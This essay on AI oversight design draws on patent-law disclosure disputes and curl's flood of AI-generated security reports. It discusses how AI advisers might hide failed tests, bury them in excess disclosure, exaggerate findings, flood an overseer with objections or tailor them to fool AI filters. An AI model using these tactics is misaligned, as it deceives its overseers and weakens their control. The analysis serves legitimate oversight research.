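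In *Burlington v. Dayco* (1988), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, complained that lawyers were making this charge in almost every major case. It called the habit "an absolute plague" and said reputable lawyers seemed to feel compelled to accuse each other "on the slenderest grounds". The court repeated the complaint in *Therasense, Inc. v. Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2011), where it tried to fix the problem.

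Even a weak allegation could help the company accused of infringement. It let the company demand documents and testimony about what the inventors had known, forced the lawyer who had obtained the patent off the owner's legal team, and made the owner look dishonest to the jury. Johnson points out that a rich defendant might raise the issue just to wear the other side down, even at extra cost to itself. An AI exposer could similarly gain if a rejected allegation left the overseer more suspicious of the rest of the report.

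### Burying the examiner

Applicants protected themselves by disclosing far too much. The Federal Circuit cites an application that listed 900 references without indicating which were most relevant. Applicants also avoided explaining why a reference mattered, because an accuser could later attack the explanation. According to Johnson, many examiners may have responded by ignoring the applicants' references and searching from scratch, which would defeat the purpose of requiring disclosure.

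An AI adviser facing a heavy penalty for any omission might attach every calibration certificate and sensor reading to its report, with two failed tests on page 600. Its rival could no longer allege that the failures were omitted, but the overseer would probably miss them. Treating minor omissions as important can therefore make disclosure less useful, even if every allegation is true.

The courts tried other solutions first. Later in 1988, the Federal Circuit ruled that even gross negligence was not enough to prove intent to deceive, but over the next two decades it gradually returned to asking what the applicant should have known. In 1992, the patent office narrowed its own rule to cover prior art that appeared to rule out a patent, leaving aside any answer from the applicant, or that contradicted a position the applicant had taken. In *Exergen v. Wal-Mart* (2009), the court required accusers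 to say exactly who withheld what, when, where and how.

### The stricter tests of 2011

The *Therasense* case concerned Abbott's patent on disposable strips for measuring blood sugar. The strips worked on whole blood without a protective membrane, and the examiner wanted to know whether a sentence in one of Abbott's earlier patents had already described a membrane as optional. Abbott submitted a sworn statement that an expert would not have understood the sentence that way. It did not disclose that it had told the European Patent Office the opposite about the same sentence.

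The trial judge found inequitable conduct, but the Federal Circuit changed the tests and sent the case back. An accuser must now show that the patent office would have refused at least one of the patent's claims if it had known about the withheld item. Separately, the accuser must prove that the applicant knew about the item, knew it was material and deliberately withheld it. Deceit must be the single most reasonable explanation of the evidence, and the court abolished the sliding scale. As an exception, outrageous acts, such as filing a plainly false sworn statement, count as material whatever their effect. Merely failing to disclose prior art does not fall under this exception.

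The new tests were hard to meet, but the same trial judge applied them to the same patent and again found inequitable conduct, as Managing IP's *Becton Dickinson succeeds under heightened inequitable conduct standard* reports.

### How often did companies make the accusation?

The accusation was common, but less common than the court believed. The majority cited an estimate that 80% of patent infringement cases included it. In *Recalibrating Our Empirical Understanding of Inequitable Conduct*, Rantanen (2013) traced that figure to a 1988 committee paper that contained no data. The court also relied on a study that found a rise from 4% of cases in 2000 to 40% in 2008. But the study's database held few of the earlier filings, and the study compared the number of documents with the number of cases, although a single case can produce dozens of documents.

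Rantanen instead counted the cases in which at least one defendant's formal answer to the lawsuit mentioned inequitable conduct.

| Year | Patent cases with an answer in the database | Cases mentioning inequitable conduct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 233 | 60 | 26% |
| 2008 | 2,093 | 863 | 41% |
| 2010 | 2,094 | 741 | 35% |
| 2012 | 3,277 | 698 | 21% |

The share of patent cases with the accusation halved between 2008 and 2012, but that may overstate the effect of the stricter rules. The number of cases with the accusation fell by only 19%, and the share fell further because the database contained many more patent cases by 2012. The decline also began before the 2011 decision. Rantanen warns that it could reflect the 2009 rule, the economy, chance or lawyers dropping one-line accusations that they had never seriously pursued.

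Few accusations succeeded even before the tests became stricter. From 1983 to 2010, the Federal Circuit ultimately found inequitable conduct about 2.5 times a year. Between 2000 and 2008, it found inequitable conduct in 26 appeals, found none in 94, and set aside the lower court's ruling in another 15. Trial courts seldom decided the question. Rantanen cites counts showing that 3,033 infringement cases included the accusation from January 2005 to May 2010, but that courts decided it on the merits in only 200.

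This shows that a count of accusations is a poor guide to the number of real omissions. The other accusations were not necessarily baseless, because, as Rantanen notes, patent owners caught in the worst conduct may have settled before a court could rule.

Successful accusations of inequitable conduct seem to have remained uncommon after the 2011 Therasense decision. Bloomberg Law's *Inequitable Conduct Accusations Still Powerful Pharma Patent Litigation Tool Post-Therasense* says that the evidence presented at trial has often fallen short, and Patent Docs' *Inequitable Conduct* calls one successful case "a relatively rare occurrence". The law firm Finnegan doubted that the decision would greatly reduce the number of accusations, because they would still cost little to make and a lot to answer, and would still bring an enormous reward if they succeeded.

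### What the stricter tests let through

Four judges dissented from the new test of importance because they thought it made hiding evidence almost risk-free. Suppose a patent is worth $1 million, and an opponent has a 30% chance of finding prior art that would have prevented it. An applicant who discloses the prior art gets nothing. If the applicant hides it and is caught, it loses only a patent it should never have had. Since it has a 70% chance of keeping the patent, hiding the prior art is worth $700,000 on average.

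The dissenters overstate this slightly, because an applicant caught hiding prior art can also lose valid parts of the patent and related patents. But the argument holds for an applicant with nothing else to lose, and it applies directly to AI advisers. If an adviser caught hiding evidence loses only an approval that the full record would not have supported, it has an incentive to hide the evidence. With a 30% chance of exposure and an approval worth 100, the fine would have to be above 233 to remove that incentive.

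The patent office sided with the dissenters. It could do little to punish concealment itself, because it lacked investigators and seldom learned of misconduct within the five years it had to bring charges. It argued that a stricter test of intent would be enough to stop applicants from disclosing too much. The majority replied that the court had already raised the standard for intent alone, in 1988, and that this had reduced neither the accusations nor the excessive disclosure.

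Requiring proof of intent also lets some real concealment go unpunished. In *The Return of the Plague*, Avery, Kempf and Liang (2018) describe a 2013 case in which a Texas judge considered the withheld prior art to be material but reluctantly found no inequitable conduct because the evidence of intent was too weak. They suggest that the Federal Circuit may have loosened this requirement in 2017, when it let a trial judge infer intent to deceive from the patent owner's misconduct during the lawsuit.

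The 2011 tests still apply, according to Crowell & Moring's *What U.S. Patent Holders Need to Know About Inequitable Conduct Right Now* (2026). The law firm cites a successful accusation from 2025 against a company that had deliberately left its collaborators off the list of inventors.

Lawyers disagree about what to do next. Swanson approves of the 2009 rule about stating details but would return to the patent office's broader test of importance. Johnson would abolish the defence, because even a stricter version is still useful as a tactic and still frightens applicants into disclosing too much.

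Unlike a court, an overseer of AI advisers can use one test for rewarding the exposer and another for punishing the adviser who left the evidence out. It could reward the exposer for any real omission that substantially shifts the overseer's belief, whether or not the omission was deliberate, and reserve heavy penalties for deliberate omissions that changed the decision. An exposer who found only one failure would still earn a reward, and advisers would have less reason to attach every certificate.

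### Exaggerated security reports

The security reports sent to curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, provide a more direct measure of exaggeration. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, an AI service that looks for security flaws in open-source software, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. A blog post, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

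| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 described a real problem, but only five were as serious as the scanner claimed, or nearly so. The maintainers lowered one of those five from medium severity to low. A penalty for invented findings would have affected at most four findings and missed the 36 real problems whose severity the scanner had exaggerated.

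The scanner may not have been as far off as this suggests, because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Still, ordinary bugs made up 80% of these findings, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Many AI-generated reports describe combinations of options that are unlikely in real use. These reports would pass a generous version of the reasonable-overseer test, since a careful maintainer might want to know about them, but they change little for the program's users.

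The maintainers say that invented reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026, while exaggeration persisted. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, describes seven new reports, one of which proved to be a vulnerability. He found the quality of AI-assisted reports high, but many still described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. As models get better at finding real problems, exaggerated reports may therefore become a bigger concern than invented ones.

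curl had already stopped paying bounties, so money from the project can't explain the scanner's exaggeration. The maintainers also consider it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, so the errors are mostly exaggerations. An overseer who discounted every claim of importance by the average exaggeration would penalize exposers who described their findings accurately, and others could respond by exaggerating more.

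### Which remedies might work?

The simplest remedy is to let the exposer suggest how important its finding is but have somebody else decide. The curl project already does this. Its maintainers assign the severity of minor reports in public, and anyone can challenge a rating with a convincing argument. This kept the 36 ordinary bugs from being recorded as vulnerabilities, but it did not stop the scanner from exaggerating, and the maintainers still had to assess every finding.

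US courts use the 2009 rule to dismiss vague accusations early. Crowell & Moring cite a 2024 case in which the judge threw out a charge because the accused company had not alleged enough to suggest that the conduct was material or deceptive. An overseer could similarly require an exposer to identify the log entry, the statement in the report that it undermines, and the conclusion that should change. An exposer might still exaggerate, but it would have to make a specific claim that others could check.

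Another option is to let the omitting adviser reply. The majority in *Therasense* gave a good argument for this when it objected that the patent office's rule could count prior art as material even if the applicant's explanation would have convinced the examiner that it was irrelevant. Similarly, a test failure that looks decisive may mean nothing if the adviser can show that the test rig lost power. DeepMind's tests of replies gave mixed results, and they are only indirect evidence about exaggerated omissions because they concerned mistakes in mathematics. The omitting adviser also has an incentive to play down whatever it left out.

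In patent law, proportionate consequences have so far only been proposed. In a separate opinion in *Therasense*, Judge O'Malley suggested letting judges strike out only part of a patent or choose another remedy that fits the misconduct, and expected this to make the accusation less attractive as a tactic. The same reasoning applies to exposure rewards. If an exposer earns $100 for any omission of at least 10 points, exaggerating a 9-point omission by one point earns it the full $100, whereas at $1 per point the same exaggeration earns it only an extra $1. Log-score payments also avoid a threshold, but they require somebody to learn the outcome.

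The exposer could also predict how far the omission should move the overseer's probability, and the overseer could score that prediction. In the example of four passes and one failure, an honest exposer would predict a drop of 14 points. The exposer should seal its prediction so that a high number doesn't influence the overseer. The overseer shouldn't score the prediction against its own final belief, because an exposer that successfully exaggerates would then make its prediction come true.

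The scoring formula can also encourage exaggeration. Suppose the exposer earns $1 for each point it predicts and loses 5 cents times the square of its error. If the accurate prediction is 14 points, the exposer earns the most by predicting 24, because the extra 10 points gain it $10 and lose it only $5. Doubling the penalty only halves the exaggeration. The overseer could instead base the reward on an independent assessment and use the prediction only to penalize errors, which would leave the exposer no reason to exaggerate.

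An independent grader could assess how important the omission is. The grader would see the report and the omitted evidence but not the name of whoever raised it. Hiding the name won't achieve much when there are only two advisers, because the grader can easily tell that a failed test, for example, helps the one arguing for rejection. Hiding the exposer's rhetoric is probably more important. Some evidence needs explaining, though, so the grader might also need a neutral technical summary.

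If the overseer is an AI model, a developer could run the decision test as an experiment. Courts have to guess what an examiner would have done with the missing evidence, but a developer could show 100 copies of the AI overseer the original report and another 100 the same report with the omitted evidence added. If 95 copies in the first group approve the component and 90 in the second do, the evidence is unlikely to be decisive. The result depends on how the copies react, so a model that overreacts to any mention of failure would still exaggerate the importance of the evidence. For the original component, the developer would need to add the two failures together as well as separately.

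## How can the overseer avoid being flooded with objections?

Suppose an exposer raises 60 objections to an adviser's report. Three are genuine, but the overseer can't tell them from the rest and has time to check only 20. It has to pick at random, so on average it finds one of the three, and 29% of the time it finds none. If the decision depends on two particular objections, as with the component's two failed tests, the overseer has an 11% chance of checking both.

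This overseer correctly judges every objection it checks but doesn't reach most of them, so better judgement wouldn't help. Penalties for false allegations help somewhat, but an overseer sets them to make lying unprofitable, and an honest objection can be profitable for the exposer even when it isn't worth the time it takes to check.

An exposer that knew which three objections were genuine would hurt its own case by adding 57 others. But often it doesn't know, and if it isn't penalized for failed objections, it should raise any that might succeed. Competition for the overseer's attention makes the flood worse. If one exposer submits the three genuine objections and another submits the other 57, the honest exposer can expect the overseer to check one of its three. It can raise that to two by submitting each objection three times in different words, but then the overseer wastes some checks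 on duplicates. The adviser that left out evidence may also want a long queue. If the advisers can object to each other's reports, one that hid failed tests could raise 57 complaints about its rival's report so that the overseer never gets to the tests.

Flooding used to be rarer because objections took work to produce. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, BitTorrent creator Bram Cohen recalls that finding a possible attack on a piece of software once took far more work than checking it, so companies that pay for security reports seldom received one with only a 1% chance of being right. He says his current company has spent significant engineering time on worthless AI-generated reports. The person who sends such a report bears almost none of that burden.

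### What happened to curl's bug bounty

The curl project has published the most detailed record of a flood. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. With so many, the maintainers feel obliged to take every security report seriously. From April 2019 until January 31, 2026, the project offered a bounty for vulnerabilities, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. For years, more than 15% of reports proved to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 that share fell below 5%.

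Convincing false reports took the most time. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a case from May 2025 that Stenberg described in a talk. The reporter explained an attack in technical detail and included output from a debugging tool, but the function the report blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugging session was fake. According to CoClaw, a website that retells the curl story, Stenberg wrote in 2025 that a report typically occupied three or four members of the security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. One report in twenty was genuine, so the team spent between 30 and 240 hours for each real vulnerability.

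AI was not the only source of bad reports. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions were AI "slop" and about 5% were real vulnerabilities. The team could not immediately identify most of the rest as AI-generated, though it often suspected that they were.

After the bounty ended, far more reports came in, and they were much better. The last two columns below are calculated from the reporting rates and confirmed shares that Stenberg gives.

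| Period | Reports per month | Share confirmed | Vulnerabilities per month | Other reports per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier years of the bounty | About 6 | 15% | 0.9 | 5 |
| January to early July 2025 | About 9 | 5% | 0.4 | 8 |
| April 2026, without a bounty | About 36 | 15–16% | 5.6 | 30 |

The first row comes from Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*. In the last row, the rate of one report every 20 hours comes from Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of April 18, 2026, and the confirmed share comes from *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). The team was therefore receiving more than ten times as many real vulnerabilities per month as in early 2025, but it also had to assess nearly four times as many other reports, many of which described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

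### Did removing the money help?

According to *AI bug bounty in 2026*, an article on the programming site dev.to, ending payments solved curl's problem. That may be partly right, but curl's experience can't show it, because two other things changed at about the same time.

When curl ended its bounty, it also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes, to GitHub. Reports fell, but Stenberg warned in his *Daniel's week* email of February 12, 2026 that the move might explain the drop and that AI slop had already reached the new inbox. On March 1, curl returned to HackerOne without a bounty, and reports soon exceeded their earlier level.

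AI tools were also improving. When asked what curl had done to get better reports in March, Stenberg replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The reports would probably have improved whether or not curl was paying for them.

Money doesn't fully explain the original flood either. HackerOne told the curl project that reports to comparable paid programmes, including those of Ruby, Rails and Node.js, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. Brockmeier also mentions someone in Stenberg's audience whose project had never offered a bounty but had seen reports increase by 600%.

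However, the comparison with paid programmes may partly reflect timing. Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, was in HackerOne's comparison group. But it received over 30 reports between December 15 and January 15, more than its security team could handle, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Stenberg still suspects that the prospect of money was a big part of curl's problem, which is plausible, but ending payments neither stopped genuine reports nor kept the total down.

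### Other bounty programmes in 2026

At Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, the queue of reports awaiting assessment grew by 334% in three weeks. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* attributes almost all of this growth to low-quality submissions, because AI had made convincing reports easy to write but no easier to check. In April, the software company Nextcloud suspended a bounty that had paid up to $10,000, saying that it, like others, had been "unable to find ways to responsibly handle" the increase in poor reports.

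The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid for curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions on March 27. It said AI was helping people find vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could fix them, and it didn't cite false reports as a reason. The fund had given 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project, and it wanted to reconsider those incentives. Node.js had no other money for rewards, so it stopped paying too, according to *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

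*AI bug bounty in 2026* reports that submissions to HackerOne rose 76% in the year to March while the share describing real vulnerabilities held at 25%. If so, genuine reports also rose 76%. For every 100 submissions a year earlier, 25 of them genuine, there were now 176, 44 of them genuine. The article's conclusion that the increase was almost entirely noise therefore doesn't follow.

### Making exposers pay a deposit

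When the audience member with the 600% increase asked for advice, Stenberg replied that every way of limiting reports also makes it harder to submit good ones. The remedies differ in which honest exposers they burden and how much.

Cohen proposes that anyone who submits a report put down a deposit of perhaps $100. Without a deposit, a 1% chance at a $5,000 bounty is worth $50, so somebody who can generate such reports for pennies has reason to send as many as possible. If the reporter loses the deposit when the report fails, the same report loses $49 on average (0.01 × $5,000 − 0.99 × $100 = −$49). The table shows how the result varies with the bounty. The bounties are close to those curl used to pay.

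| Bounty | Average result of a 1% chance | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (low severity) | −$94 | 16.7% |
| $2,500 (medium) | −$74 | 3.8% |
| $5,000 (high) | −$49 | 2.0% |
| $10,000 (critical) | +$1 | 1.0% |

A flat deposit is hardest on people who honestly report minor flaws. At curl's usual success rate of 15%, someone reporting a low-severity flaw would lose $10 on average. The deposit does least to deter people who call a flaw critical, and Stenberg says the $10,000 prize is why "every report is labeled critical". An overseer could instead set the deposit at a tenth of the reward claimed. The exposer would then need a 9% chance of success to break even, whatever the size of the claim, and exaggerating would require a larger deposit.

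Cohen would like to return the deposit to anyone who made an honest mistake. That protects honest reporters, but it can also make long-shot reports worth filing again. With a $5,000 bounty and a $100 deposit, a report with a 1% chance of success becomes profitable again once the organiser refunds the deposit on half of all failed reports. Since AI can make any report look honest, Cohen suggests that arguments over refunds might force organisers to charge a plain fee instead.

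Deposits also give the overseer a reason to reject good objections. Cohen warns that scammers could set up bounties for fake projects full of flaws, collect the deposits and never pay the bounties. One of Cohen's readers proposes giving forfeited deposits to charity. The overseer would then no longer profit from keeping deposits unfairly, but would still save money by refusing to pay bounties.

Stenberg considered charging and decided against it for the time being. Collecting small sums from people in many countries is complicated, and disputed payments would create more work. A charge would also keep out some people with real findings. Most of these problems disappear when developers train AI exposers, because the deposit is then only a number subtracted from a score. It amounts to a penalty for a rejected allegation, and it fails in the same way if the overseer believes lies as often as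 the truth. A deposit of real money also limits how many objections an exposer can have open at once, so an exposer with $1,000 can afford ten.

### Relying on the exposer's record

Sherlock, a company that ran contests to find flaws in blockchain software, once charged people for invalid findings. It replaced the charge with two conditions for payment, described in its *Meeting the Payout Criteria*. Contestants needed at least two valid findings in total, and at least 20% of everything they had ever submitted had to be valid. Sherlock withheld their winnings until they met both conditions. The first condition was meant to stop people from opening many accounts and submitting one speculative finding from each.

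The 20% rule allows an exposer four invalid findings for every valid one. The exposer with three genuine objections could raise at most 15 in all, which the overseer would have time to check. But the rule would permanently deny payment to an honest exposer whose objections succeeded 15% of the time, a rate that was once normal at curl. It would also let an exposer with a good record, such as 20 valid findings out of 40, submit 60 worthless ones before falling to the limit.

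CodeHawks, which runs similar contests, counts each contest separately to prevent this. CodeHawks' *What is a finding?* says that contestants lose their payment if more than 85% of their findings in a contest are invalid. Luck matters more when the count covers only one contest, because the sample is smaller. Suppose an honest contestant submits seven findings, each with a 30% chance of being valid. There is a 25% chance that exactly one is valid. The other six make 86% of the findings invalid, so the contestant earns nothing despite having found a real flaw.

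Rules like these burden newcomers most. In January 2026, Node.js began requiring a minimum score on HackerOne's measure of past report quality. Newcomers could still submit a few reports at first, but in February the project stopped allowing this and told them to contact its security team directly. This could exclude many useful people. Stenberg notes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never reported anything to it before.

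A track record is useful only if exposers can't discard a bad one. Stenberg tried banning people who sent AI slop, but they could open new accounts the next day. Bugcrowd now checks people's identities before they can submit to some programmes, and it bans accounts for ten or more invalid reports. A limit on the number of invalid reports, rather than their share, could punish a prolific researcher who is nearly always right.

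Developers can avoid the newcomer problem by testing a new AI exposer on reports from which they have deliberately removed evidence. The exposer would then have a record before it raised its first real objection. Developers would have to repeat the tests after further training, because the updated model might behave differently.

### Letting the exposer choose what to check first

An exposer often knows more about its own objections than the overseer does, and the overseer can use that knowledge by limiting how many failed objections each exposer may raise. Tennis players, for instance, could traditionally dispute a few line calls per set and kept a challenge if they were right. An overseer could similarly give each exposer five challenges and take one away whenever it rejects an objection, so that it wastes at most five checks on any exposer. If the exposer can tell which three of its 60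 objections are genuine, it will raise those first, and the overseer will find all three.

Limiting how many challenges the exposer can lose works badly if it can't tell which of its objections are genuine. If it raised them in random order until it had lost five challenges, it would expose an average of only 0.26 genuine omissions, compared with one if it had flooded the overseer. The limit can also stop an honest exposer from reporting every omission if the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose the overseer wrongly rejects 30% of true allegations, and the exposer has ten real omissions to report but can lose only two challenges. There is an 80% chance that it will reach the limit before it can raise the tenth. Doubly-efficient debate is stricter, since it allows one challenge and decides the whole debate on it.

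Ranking objections by stake is a gentler way to limit the volume, because the overseer can still check low-ranked objections if it has time. The exposer decides how much to risk on each objection, and the overseer checks those with the highest stakes first. For a reward of $100, an exposer who is 90% sure could stake up to $900 without losing money on average, while one who is 10% sure could stake only about $11. The size of a stake is therefore a rough measure of the exposer's confidence.

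The overseer can give each AI adviser the same budget of points to put on its objections, say 100 per case. If advisers used real money, a rich one could buy its way to the front of the queue. With equal budgets, three genuine objections with 33 points each would rank ahead of a rival's 57 weak ones sharing 100 points. A budget also stops an adviser from burying genuine objections under its own complaints. A likely but trivial omission could still outrank an uncertain one that would change the decision, so the reward for each objection should depend on how important it proves to be.

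### Requiring a test before anyone reads the objection

In 2025, false security reports were exhausting curl's maintainers, but AI-generated code contributions caused them little trouble. Stenberg explains that about 200 automated checks run on each contribution, and nobody has to look at it until it passes. Security reports had no such filter, so a person had to read every one.

Other organisations ask reporters to do the testing. Nextcloud accepts only problems that reporters have reproduced themselves, with screenshots as proof. Apple asks for either a working attack or a reliable demonstration, and discourages long AI-written descriptions. Stenberg notes that when a report has no demonstration, the maintainers have to build one. Asking the exposer for a demonstration therefore gives them work that somebody would have to do anyway.

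The overseer should run the test itself, since exposers can fake screenshots as easily as someone faked the debugging session in the report to curl. Even a real test can mislead. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a demonstration that seemed to show a leak in an encryption library but had actually detected a value it had computed itself.

A simple program can do much of the checking when an objection alleges an omission. The exposer would name the log entry and the part of the report that should mention it, and the program would confirm that the entry exists and is missing from the report. This would filter out an invented third failure before the overseer spent time on it. An objection about forty omitted calibration certificates would still pass, because the program can't judge whether they matter. Requiring a log entry also shuts out an exposer who has good reason to suspect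 an omission but no access to the log. That exposer would need a way to request the log first.

Requiring a demonstration with each objection no longer limits the number of objections as it once did. Stenberg writes in one of the posts collected with *curl on OSS-Scanner* that producing a demonstration used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "just a prompt or two". A demonstration still makes each objection quicker to check, but an AI exposer can produce demonstrations as fast as it produces objections.

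### Filtering with other AI models

The overseer could have other AI models read the objections first. HackerOne now offers AI tools for validating reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Even a mediocre filter can help. Suppose it removes 80% of the 57 baseless objections and wrongly removes 10% of the three genuine ones. The overseer can then check all of the remaining objections, about 14, and finds 2.7 genuine ones on average instead of one. If the filter wrongly removed half of the genuine objections, the overseer would still find 1.5 on average.

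Agarwal built a filter of this kind and used it for 31 days on seven targets, including security software and the official specification of a programming language. Some AI agents argued that a suspected flaw was real, while others were told to refute it. Some of the refuters saw only the claim, so that the arguments for it would not sway them. Suspected flaws that survived went on to practical tests and then to a model from a different developer. The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws. It also lowered the severity rating in eight of the nine cases where Agarwal measured this, which suggests that a filter could catch some exaggeration too.

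In an early version that did not require practical tests, more than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and endorsed a claim that it had a flaw letting attackers decrypt messages by watching how the software handled altered ones. Ten of the agents were assigned to review this claim, and all ten confirmed it. Another agent then compiled the software and ran three test cases. The software responded identically in cases where the flaw would have produced different responses, so the flaw did not exist. The reviewers had all made the same mistaken assumption about what a valid-looking message revealed.

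Asking more copies of a model to review an objection therefore adds little if they all reason the same way. The agents also unanimously dismissed a real flaw in a library that manages colours in images, because triggering it seemed to need a 174-megabyte file that an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. An agent with a different assignment later found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number.

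Agarwal developed the method while using it, ran it alone and did not test which parts mattered. He also did not measure how many real flaws it discarded, which an honest exposer would most want to know. An overseer could estimate that number by checking a random sample of the objections its filter rejects. The sample would also help show whether exposers had learned to tailor their objections to the filter, as training would encourage them to do.

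### When most of the objections are worth hearing

By April 2026, curl's main problem had shifted from false reports to what Stenberg called "a massive load of good reports". By late May the project was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. After confirming a vulnerability, the team also had to write a fix, find out when the mistake first appeared and publish an explanation. In his *Daniel's week* email of June 5, 2026, Stenberg wrote that thirteen vulnerabilities were awaiting publication and that security reports had kept him from reviewing other improvements to curl.

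Curl's maintainers responded by refusing all vulnerability reports throughout July. They came back rested and knew of no harm from the pause, though they could not rule it out. In mid-September, they received a report of one of curl's worst flaws in years. They confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the flaw with 21 less serious ones due to be fixed in that release. If the same report had arrived in early July, it would have waited for weeks. In October, the overloaded team made minor reports public, partly so that others could share the work.

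If exposers raise 60 genuine objections and the overseer can check only 20, 40 will go unchecked. Penalties for false allegations can't prevent this, and neither can deposits that honest exposers get back or limits on challenges that don't count the successful ones. Word limits like those DeepMind put on its critic make each objection quicker to read, but they don't limit the number of objections.

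A nonrefundable fee would limit genuine objections too. Suppose the 60 omissions differ in importance, and the rewards for exposing them rise in steps of a dollar from $1 for the least important to $60 for the most. With a fee of $40 per objection, exposers who know what their findings are worth will raise only the 20 that pay more than $40. These are the most important omissions, and the overseer can check them all. But the fee also takes $40 from each useful exposure, so exposers will search less unless the overseer raises the rewards. The overseer should charge the fee only when the queue is full, since at other times it would want to hear about the smaller omissions.

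The adviser accused of an omission can also do some of the checking. The overseer could ask it to accept or dispute each objection, check only the disputed ones, and penalize it for disputing any that prove correct. This saves the most time when most objections are correct, because an honest adviser would accept them. The penalty for disputing a correct objection must exceed what the adviser gains by delaying, and the penalty for an honest oversight must be mild, or the adviser will dispute everything. Heavy penalties for oversights would also lead it to put too much in its next report.

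An overseer choosing between two decisions can also check just a sample of the objections, because it only needs to know whether it can rely on a report. Curl's maintainers can't do this, since they have to repair every vulnerability. If the overseer checks 20 of the 60 objections at random and upholds 18, it can make the adviser correct the report before anyone reads the other 40. It would still have to pay exposers for genuine objections it never checked, perhaps at the average rate for the sample, or they would have less reason to look for omissions next time.
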